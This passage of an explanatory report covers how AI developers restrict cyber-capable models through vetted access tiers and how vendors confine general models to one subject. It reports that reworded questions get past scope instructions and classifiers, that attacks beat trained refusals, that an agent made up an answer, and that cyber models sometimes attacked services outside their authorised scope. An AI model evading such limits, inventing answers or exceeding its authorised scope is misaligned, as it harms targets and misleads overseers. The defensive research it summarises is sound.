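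On most products, an administrator must then turn on the new settings for particular people. In the two higher tiers, only members of the team named in the application may have access. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Anthropic retains data on approved users' activity to look for misuse, although it exempts some organisations. By default, it requires that people can review the automated alerts. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

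A model under these controls is still general-purpose. The loosened classifiers detect dangerous cyber work, so they would presumably let the hospital's security team draft a staff rota. Drafting it would conflict only with the use the team stated in its application. Anthropic has little reason to worry about the rota, because its programme is meant only to keep one dangerous ability away from most people.

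### Project Glasswing from April to October 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 participants: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for work on the participants' own systems and on open-source software.

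Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its strong coding and reasoning. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. These discoveries were a reason to give the model to defenders quickly and to keep it from everyone else until the defenders had patched their software.

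People whom Anthropic had not approved also gained access to Mythos in April, even though the programme was then at its smallest.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access.

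Anthropic then opened models of this class to the public by releasing two versions. Claude Fable 5, the general release, blocked dual-use cyber work, while Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5. At one point the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models, but by late August Anthropic was extending Mythos 5 to new customers.

Anthropic restricted another public model, Claude Opus 5, more selectively. SecurityWeek reports that the model's classifiers let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but block penetration testing (simulated attacks), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs. In Anthropic's chat and coding apps, an older model answers the blocked requests. Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The distinction between source code and compiled programs makes some sense,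 because a company has the source code of its own products and an outsider often has only the compiled version. However, it does not protect open-source projects, because attackers can read their code as easily as defenders can.

On 21 August Anthropic started to offer Mythos 5 through products that do not let users prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background for one defined task and return only the result, such as a list of suggested patches. Users therefore have no way to ask for an exploit. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, could use Mythos 5 to scan code they owned, and a person had to approve every patch.

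This arrangement comes closer than any other in Glasswing to limiting a model to one purpose, because the product's design restricts its inputs and outputs, as a bleed detector's does. It still leaves some risk, because an attacker could use a precise description of an unpatched flaw. That risk depends largely on whether customers scan only their own code.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and moved the existing members to Specialized Access. All three tiers include Mythos models. An independent researcher with a paid account and a verified identity can therefore use a later version of the model that Anthropic shared with about 50 organisations in April. The researcher would face much stricter cyber classifiers than a professional attack-testing team.

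### What the participants found

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities, about a quarter, were of high or critical severity.

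The partners' total is probably too low, because it comes from only some of them. It is also hard to check, because the partners searched private code and outsiders can't confirm what they found there or how severe it was. The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws older tools would have caught, or how many the partners have fixed.

Much of the work was verification. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's open-source scan had produced 6,202 candidates that looked high or critical in severity. By then, analysis had confirmed 1,726 vulnerabilities, 1,094 of them high or critical. These figures don't give an error rate, because the remaining candidates may have included both false alarms and ones not yet checked. In June, Anthropic said that the bottleneck in cybersecurity was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

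Outsiders can examine the open-source findings in Anthropic's public ledger. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger after five months and could not reproduce Anthropic's count of 421 findings that the affected projects had fixed. It complained that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, which made its dates misleading. VulnCheck still considered such models very valuable for finding flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how the company marks findings it later withdraws, and notes that three totals were lower in November than in October.

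Even a perfect count would measure only the benefit of letting defenders use the model, not how well the programme kept attackers out.

### Anthropic's test of the tiers

Anthropic also tested how much the classifiers block in different tiers. Help Net Security reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts under each setting at each of ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. With no programme access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded.

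The model was the same throughout, so the filters account for the difference. None of the 16 failures in the Red Team tier involved a block, which suggests that those tasks were too hard for the model. In the Defense tier, the four successes and 46 blocked attempts add up to 50, so it appears that every attempt the classifiers did not block succeeded.

Fifty attempts sound like more evidence than they are, because five attempts at one challenge are likely to turn out alike. A standard correction for this is

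effective number of attempts = 50 ÷ (1 + 4ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same challenge. If ρ is 0, the attempts are independent and all 50 count in full. If ρ is 1, they amount to only ten. The table gives 95% confidence intervals by Wilson's method, a common choice for small samples, for independent attempts and for a ρ of 0.5, which is an illustrative guess that leaves about 17 effective attempts.

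| Access | Blocked | Succeeded | Interval if independent | Interval if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 (0%) | 0–7% | 0–19% |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 (8%) | 3–19% | 2–30% |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 (68%) | 54–79% | 44–85% |

The Defense and Red Team intervals don't overlap even with the correction, so the Defense classifiers almost certainly stop a large share of these attacks, but the exact share is much less certain. The four successes might all come from one challenge that the classifiers fail to recognise, or from four different challenges, which would be more worrying. Anthropic also chose and ran the test itself. Results on a fixed set of challenges are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform against an attacker who keeps rewording a blocked request.

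No equivalent test measures how often the Defense classifiers would stop the hospital's team from doing something its tier allows. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some of these *false refusals*.

In the Red Team tier, Anthropic restricts use almost entirely through vetting and terms. It still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but 50 attempts at offensive tasks triggered none of these blocks. If an approved tester turned the model on a company that had never agreed to a test, the requests would look like those for a legitimate job, because a job's legitimacy depends on a contract that the classifiers can't verify. Anthropic would have to rely on its background checks, on the tester's fear of losing access or facing prosecution, and on noticing the misuse in its records afterwards.

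### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme for verified defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a wider set of security products named Daybreak. On 10 August 2026 the company divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved users OpenAI's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level filters on cyber requests. Daybreak Red added models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading companies' models.

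OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often each model responds to advanced requests, such as those for chains of exploits or ways around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The 1.5% figure comes from an OpenAI test that covers only advanced and mostly offensive requests, but TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* applies it to the requests defenders usually make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. If that were right, GPT-5.6 Sol would be almost useless for defence. OpenAI recommends Blue for code review, malware analysis and finding vulnerabilities, and the test doesn't show how often the model refuses those requests.

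The figures show that OpenAI has two layers of restriction: system-level filters outside the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's own training to refuse such requests. Because of that training, removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. OpenAI had to train a different model to get rid of most of the refusals. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, successes rose from none to 34 when the company changed its classifier settings.

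GPT-5.6-Cyber seems to have differed from GPT-5.6 Sol mainly in its greater willingness to help. It beat Sol on one benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but did no better on a harder exploit benchmark. It also scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, is a clearer case of a reserved capability. OpenAI claims that it outperforms the general model GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to CyberScoop reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" under its safety framework, above the "High" rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop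 working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI first gave its new cybersecurity model to a small number of Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber available to all Red customers on the same day. In late November, customers still needed separate approval, in addition to Red access, to use GPT-6 Cyber.

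OpenAI has also tried to make the model itself respect the limits of a job. A tester might have permission to attack one server but not the machine next to it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, GPT-6 Cyber without special instructions avoided exploiting services outside the authorised scope 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Violations fell from about one in 18 tests to one in 1,400. If the result holds outside OpenAI's own tests, it reduces the risk that an honest user's model will attack the wrong machine, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest user who describes that machine as authorised.

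According to OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, by late November Blue access no longer loosened the filters on the newest general models. Individual researchers, who can normally apply only for Blue, get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol. Organisations with Red access get fewer refusals from both models. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

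Ordinary Daybreak members may use the models only for internal work. OpenAI reaches other organisations through security vendors. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes the partner programme that OpenAI started in June to let approved vendors build its models into their products. In August OpenAI added its specialised cyber models to the programme.

### Google's Fairwind

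In July, Google also restricted access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model that had found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The standard version had found 47. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* notes that Google had not published the rate of false alarms or how many of the suggested patches developers accepted.

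The company launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners, with priority for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Partners received a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and then writes and checks the patches. Fairwind was larger at its launch than Glasswing had been in June, but the difference in size is weak evidence about risk because the two companies shared different models.

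Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* has rules similar to Anthropic's. Google runs background checks on organisations and reviews their security history. A partner may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track what those employees do, and may not share or resell the model. Permitted dual-use work includes reverse engineering and authorised attack simulations, for defence or academic research.

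Fairwind at first gave partners a small, cheap model designed to scan large amounts of code. By November, Shao reports, Google was also offering vetted defenders its most advanced general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. This model is far more versatile, so restricting what partners do with it depends more heavily on Google's checks and terms.

### How widely to open access

OpenAI argues for wide access because defenders have less and less time to prepare for attackers who will increasingly use AI, including to run fully automated attacks. In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour, but concluded that getting them to defenders was worth the risk. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes the aim as helping to "democratize patching vulnerable software at machine speed".

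Anthropic has been more cautious about direct access. In June it said that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It therefore gave access to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that one patch would protect as many people as possible. The same reasoning applies to the products that return only results, which spread the benefit without letting more people steer the model.

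OpenAI and Anthropic agree on more than this suggests. Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Both companies now accept individuals at their lower tier. OpenAI gives Blue users its newest general models with standard safeguards, while Anthropic lets individuals in Defense Access use Mythos models with somewhat looser safeguards.

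The value of reserving models for defenders depends largely on how soon attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. If so, making smaller defenders wait a long time for access would leave them exposed and delay attackers only briefly. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report in which some researchers complained that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who download open models and remove the guardrails.

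This complaint is persuasive for tasks that the open models can already do, because a refusal then delays the defender without hindering the attacker. It is less persuasive for GPT-6 Cyber if, as OpenAI's results suggest, the model can exploit flaws that weaker models can't. An attacker who gained access through a stolen account or a dishonest customer would then have a new capability.

The shortage of people to fix flaws complicates the case for widening access quickly. Another thousand organisations with access would find more vulnerabilities, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, already have more reports than they can handle. Access to models that write and test patches, or money for the people who review those patches, may do more good than access to models that find more flaws. Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security in August, partly to automate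 scanning and patching.

### Which steps were planned expansion

Anthropic announced most of Glasswing's growth in advance. At launch, it said it intended the work "to grow in scope", eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class at scale, and would open a verification programme for security professionals. In June it said the programme would give Mythos-class abilities to many more organisations, and in August it told defenders to expect this within weeks. The June expansion, the release of Fable 5 and the October merger were all part of this plan, so they were not scope creep.

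The review behind these steps is harder to judge than the announcements. Anthropic decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and at the launch it set no figure for them to reach. The published tier test is useful evidence, but it came out with the October expansion, so outsiders could not question it beforehand. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, which provides a check from outside the company, but only for the smallest tier.

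Allowing participants to use Mythos for customers was a larger change than the growth in their numbers. In April, participants were to scan their own systems and open-source code. By October, a security firm could apply to use the model on behalf of its clients. This expansion was also planned, since Anthropic had announced it in August and reviews each service separately.

Glasswing's original members went through the least review. Help Net Security reports that they moved into Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks, without reapproval for the models they already used. New applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and that the Red Team tier is too restrictive for their work. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need Specialized Access for defence. The move may only have preserved abilities the original members already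 had, but they did not have to show that they still needed them.

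## Keeping a general-purpose model on its assigned subject

Access rules determine who may use a model, but an approved user can still ask it about anything. Suppose the bleed detector's vendor adds a chat assistant to explain to hospital staff how to install the software, what an alert means and how to report a fault. Because the vendor built the assistant on a general-purpose model, it could also plan a nurse's holiday or say whether a particular scan shows a bleed. The holiday plan would be harmless, but the opinion on the scan would be a diagnosis from a system that nobody has tested for diagnosis.

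An out-of-scope answer may also be made up. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose task was to get a colleague's approval to delete some code repositories. The colleague asked something the agent had no information about, and the agent replied "1-2 weeks".

The vendor can tell the model to stay on its subject, screen its inputs and outputs with a classifier, train it to refuse other requests, or check the model's internal activity for signs of an out-of-scope request. None of these methods removes the model's other abilities. An agent that uses tools also needs limits on those tools.

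### Instructions in the system prompt

The simplest limit is a paragraph in the *system prompt*, the text that a developer places before every conversation. The vendor's prompt might tell the model to answer only questions about the bleed detector and give a set reply to everything else. The model receives this text with the user's question and itself determines whether the question is in scope. The vendor needs no training data and can change the limit in minutes, though each request requires processing slightly more text. However, because the model receives both the rule and the question as text, the wording of a question can affect whether the model follows the rule.

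In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well such instructions work. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and an HR assistant. Each prompt described the agent's role, what it could and couldn't do, how to resist manipulation and what to say when refusing, with examples.

In English, each agent received 50 in-scope questions, which three people had checked, and 3,351 factual exam questions on unrelated subjects. It also received versions of the exam questions that another model had reworded to resemble the agent's own subject. The table shows the larger model from each open family and the flagship model from each closed family. The figures in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters.

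| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Out-of-scope questions refused | Reworded out-of-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Phi-4 (15) | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% |
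| Gemma-3 (27) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Across 12 open models, two from each family, rewording the questions cut the average refusal rate from about 70% to about 26%. An instruction alone would therefore be a poor limit for most of these models if users had any reason to get around it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better, but cheaper models from the same developers did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 37% of the reworded questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 78% of them but only 8% of the plain ones.

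Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score, the harmonic mean of the share of in-scope questions accepted (A) and the average of the two refusal rates (R):

score = 2AR ÷ (A + R)

On this score, Mistral (80.0) beats the largest Qwen-3 (77.8), even though Mistral refused 27% of the valid questions and Qwen-3 only 1%. The score gives disguised questions as much weight as plain ones, so a hospital whose staff aren't trying to trick the assistant would probably prefer Qwen-3.

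The exam questions were also far from the agents' subjects. Asking the hospital's assistant whether a scan shows a bleed sounds relevant without any rewording, so these refusal rates may be too optimistic for the requests that matter most there. But all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A determined user could get past even the flagship models, despite their high refusal rates. Lei and colleagues got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an out-of-scope coding question with a further rewording, whose details they withheld.

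Once a model answers one out-of-scope question, it can become more likely to answer others in the same conversation. The HR assistant built on Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions and 68.9% of reworded ones, much better than that model's average across the agents. After it had answered one reworded question, it refused only 53.0% of plain questions and 2.8% of reworded ones. Mistral still refused nearly all plain questions after such a failure, but its refusal rate for reworded ones fell from 93% to 29%.

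Lei and colleagues also conclude that models that reason step by step before answering are easier to lead off topic, but their data are mixed. Reasoning cut the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3's refusal rate on reworded questions from 17% to 4% but raised the 30-billion-parameter version's rate from 24% to 93%.

### Two cheap additions to the prompt

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training and work by adding text after the user's question. A *reminder* tells the model to go back to its system prompt before answering. A *restatement* asks the model to reduce the question to its shortest form and respond to that, which removes much of the wording that disguises an off-topic question.

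| Model | Remedy | In-scope questions accepted | Reworded out-of-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70) | Reminder | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | Restatement | 99.6% → 91.4% | 4.2% → 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | Reminder | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | Restatement | 99.1% → 98.4% | 63.4% → 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Reminder | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
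| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Restatement | 96.7% → 81.9% | 37.3% → 70.6% |
| Gemma-3 (27) | Reminder | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% |
| Gemma-3 (27) | Restatement | 73.7% → 92.7% | 18.2% → 19.5% |

The one-sentence reminder almost completely fixed the problem for Llama-3.3, raising its combined score by 41 points. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused more than 40% of valid questions, and its score fell by 8 points. The effect also depends on language. In Hindi, the reminder cut the share of valid questions that Mistral accepted from 67% to 19%. A vendor therefore has to test a remedy on the model and in the languages the vendor will use.

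The vendor also has to repeat the test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that the company that supplies the underlying model may release a new version that behaves differently, even if the hospital's software hasn't changed. The framework recommends regression tests, which here would mean a fixed set of valid and out-of-scope questions that the vendor reruns after each change.

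### Topic classifiers and false refusals

A *topic classifier* labels text as in or out of scope. The vendor can use it to check requests before they reach the main model or to check the model's answers. Checking requests is cheaper because the main model never processes the ones that are rejected. Checking answers can catch an out-of-scope answer to a request that looked innocent, but the vendor has already paid for that answer, and users have to wait for the check.

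Anthropic's cyber classifiers look for particular dangers. A topic classifier has a more open-ended job because it must reject all unrelated requests, from holiday plans to diagnoses, and no set of training examples can cover them all. In the IBM study *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) call relevance classifiers brittle and easy to circumvent, but the only classifier they tested reads the main model's internal activity.

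Even an accurate classifier produces many false refusals when most requests are valid. As a hypothetical example, suppose the hospital assistant receives 100,000 requests, 3% of them out of scope, and the classifier refuses 95% of those and 2% of the valid requests. Of its 4,790 refusals, 1,940 would be of valid requests.

| | Out of scope | Valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |
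| Refused | 2,850 | 1,940 | 4,790 |
| Answered | 150 | 95,060 | 95,210 |

The classifier lets 150 out-of-scope requests through, and 1,940 of its 4,790 refusals, about 40%, are wrong. In general,

share of refusals that are wrong = f(1 − q) ÷ (f(1 − q) + cq)

where q is the share of requests that are out of scope, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of valid requests that it refuses. The arithmetic is the same as for the bleed detector's false alarms. If only 0.5% of requests were out of scope, about 81% of refusals would be wrong, although the classifier would be no worse.

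The vendor can make the classifier stricter. If it caught 99% of out-of-scope requests but refused 6% of valid ones, only 30 out-of-scope requests would get through. But it would wrongly refuse 5,820 valid ones, which is about 32 more false refusals for each additional out-of-scope request it stopped. That could be worthwhile if the 120 additional requests were for diagnoses, but not if they were for holiday plans. False refusals can also reduce safety, because some of the 5,820 refused requests might come from technicians trying to report a fault.

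A second classifier that checks the model's answers would help most if its errors were independent of the first one's. In that case, with the original error rates for both, only seven or eight out-of-scope requests would get past the pair, and false refusals would rise to about 3,840. In practice, a request that gets past one classifier is probably more likely than average to get past the other.

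### Training the model to refuse

The vendor can also build the limit into the model by training it further. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model on many example requests, pairing valid ones with good answers and out-of-scope ones with refusals. The model itself still determines whether a request is in scope, as it does with a system prompt, but it has now been trained on examples of that decision. The vendor has to collect the examples, and retrain when it changes the model or the scope.

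Yunis and colleagues compared fine-tuning with several alternatives. *Preference training* shows the model a better and a worse reply to each request and trains it to favour the better one. *Circuit breakers*, a method that other researchers designed to stop dangerous answers, alters the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For a valid request x, training minimises

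‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

which keeps the activations h where they were before training. For an out-of-scope request, it minimises

max(0, cos(h_new(x), h_old(x)))

where the cosine is 1 if the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The training therefore pushes the activations for an out-of-scope request away from the pattern that used to produce an answer, and the model's output falls apart. When the researchers asked one such model for a letter to a younger self, it mostly repeated "words" and "TV". A product would need to detect such output and show the user a proper refusal instead.

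The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small model. In one test, the researchers allowed six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and trained the model to refuse maths and programming. In the other, they swapped the two groups. "Unfamiliar" requests were out of scope and of a kind that did not appear in training. The last row is for a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

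| Method | Language tasks permitted: valid refused | Language tasks permitted: unfamiliar refused | Maths and code permitted: valid refused | Maths and code permitted: unfamiliar refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
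| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

All the trained methods refused at least 95% of requests of the kinds they had been trained to refuse, but they differed on unfamiliar requests. When the training refusals covered only maths and programming, the fine-tuned model refused fewer unfamiliar requests than the same model with just a system prompt. It had apparently learned to refuse only maths and programming rather than everything outside its job. Fine-tuning improved as the researchers added more kinds of out-of-scope examples, while circuit breakers had the advantage when there were few kinds.

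Fine-tuning also raised the model's score on the permitted language tasks from 0.25 to 0.46, because the training taught it to do them. Circuit breakers left the score at 0.25 and kept the original model's false refusals, as expected, since the method is designed to preserve how the model responds to valid requests.

Yunis and colleagues also tried seven ways of tricking the models. The probe and the methods that used circuit breakers resisted these attacks better than the system prompt or plain fine-tuning, but none was close to perfect. One likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning changed the activations mainly near the end of a prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout, which leaves fewer places where an attack can succeed.

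But circuit breakers were hard to set up. Small changes in the number of training steps caused large swings in the results, and the best layers to alter differed between models. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor that rents a closed model over the internet cannot use it. Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning and probes unless the out-of-scope examples lack variety. They worked with models of up to eight billion parameters, so a vendor with a much larger one would have to check whether the ranking still holds.

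### Signs of an out-of-scope request inside the model

A probe leaves the main model unchanged. Yunis and colleagues built one by averaging the activations at each layer while the model read a request, joining the averages, and training a small network to label the result "accept" or "reject". The probe needed training examples of both kinds and performed badly on the smallest model they tried, perhaps because a smaller model packs more information into fewer numbers.

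*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, a preprint from May 2026, needs only in-scope examples. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a layer's activations into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as company takeovers or software updates. The method discards features that are active in all sorts of text and keeps the ten strongest at each layer. It then learns which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next:

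p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) ÷ (N(i) + αD)

Here C(i, j) is the number of times feature j followed feature i in the in-scope examples, N(i) is the sum of those counts over all j, D is the number of features, and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. A new request's score is the average of −log p over its own pairs. A high score means the request took an unusual path through the model, and the software rejects requests that score above a threshold.

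The preprint compares this method with a *likelihood ratio*, which shows whether a text is more probable under the general model or under a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text. The table gives the share of in-scope texts each method would refuse at a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of out-of-scope texts. The model was Gemma-2 with two billion parameters.

| In scope | Out of scope | Sparse autoencoders | Likelihood ratio |
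|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 62% | 0.7% |
| Requests about music, books and films | Requests about weather and restaurants | 15% | 15% |
| One of four news topics | The other three | 3–51% | 67–80% |
| 150 kinds of request to an assistant | Any other request | 83% | 56% |

The new method is much worse at the easy task of separating film reviews from newsgroup posts, but better at telling news topics apart. Neither method would suit an assistant with 150 permitted kinds of request. According to the preprint, the features are too coarse to distinguish so many specific tasks. Using a nine-billion-parameter model reduced the false refusal rate from 83% to 48%, which is still far too high for a hospital.

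This method's advantage is that a developer can look up why the software accepted a request. When business news was the allowed subject, the science and technology articles it accepted were mostly about technology companies' earnings. Those are arguably business stories, so some of the errors come from how the articles were labeled. However, the method requires access to the model's internals and a trained autoencoder for every layer.

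Developers can also use activations to change what the model does. In *activation steering*, software adds a fixed set of numbers to a layer's activations to make refusal more likely. Lei and colleagues found that this helped less than changing the prompt. For a bank helper built on a four-billion-parameter Qwen-3, it raised refusals of reworded questions from 24% to 45% but lowered acceptance of valid ones from 97% to 91%. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies a version of steering to models that take images as well as text. It reports a better balance between refusals and false refusals than the comparison methods, as judged by both human graders and a language model.

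### Domain certification

Tests of these methods show only how they performed on the requests tried. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) proposes a filter with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any prompt.

The filter needs a second, much smaller model that has seen only in-scope text. The main model reads the prompt x and produces a candidate answer y of N tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Software then compares two probabilities: L(y|x), the main model's probability of giving that answer to that prompt, and G(y), the small model's probability of writing the same answer without seeing any prompt. It releases the answer only if

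L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where the vendor chooses k. With k = 2, the main model may find the answer up to four times as probable per token, on average, as the small model does. If an answer fails, the main model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

Most in-scope answers pass because both models assign them a fairly high probability. A recipe or a poem would usually fail because the small model was not trained on anything like it and assigns it a tiny probability.

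The guarantee is a ceiling on M(y|x), the probability that the whole system releases a particular answer y:

1. An answer that fails the test has no chance of release, so any ceiling holds for it.
2. For an answer that passes, the probability of releasing it on a given try is the probability that all earlier tries failed, multiplied by L(y|x).
3. The probability that all earlier tries failed is at most 1, and L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), because the answer passed the test. Each try therefore adds at most 2^(kN) × G(y).
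4. Adding up T tries gives M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

If the small model gives a 20-token out-of-scope answer a probability of 2^-120, then with k = 2 and T = 1 the ceiling is 2^40 × 2^-120 = 2^-80, or roughly one in 10^24. Allowing ten tries would raise it to ten in 10^24.

The ceiling holds for every prompt because it does not depend on the prompt. An attacker can write a prompt that makes the main model almost certain to give the forbidden answer, but the small model never receives that prompt, so G(y) stays at 2^-120. If the prompt raises L(y|x) above 2^-80, the answer fails the test.

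### Why the guarantee covers one answer at a time

A forbidden request has a huge number of possible answers, since every change of wording counts as a different one. Adding up the ceilings on each answer's probability would give a ceiling on the probability of releasing any of them. With about 23 plausible choices for each of 20 tokens, there would be roughly 2^90 answers. If each had a ceiling of 2^-80, the sum would be 2^10, or 1,024. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so that sum doesn't limit how often the system could give a forbidden answer.

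For answers of a fixed length, the sum equals T × 2^(kN) multiplied by the small model's total probability for all the forbidden answers. In the example, the sum falls below 1 only if that total probability is less than 2^-40, about one in a trillion. Nobody can check this because the forbidden answers can't all be listed.

Emde and colleagues therefore report the highest ceiling among a finite test set of out-of-scope answers. They suggest that a company that receives ten requests a second and could tolerate one such answer a year should aim for a ceiling of about 10^-9. This is low enough for a single answer, because ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so users would see that answer at most 0.3 times a year on average. But if the set contained 1,000 answers, each with that ceiling, the guarantee would allow up to 315 out-of-scope answers a year on average.

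### What certification costs and misses

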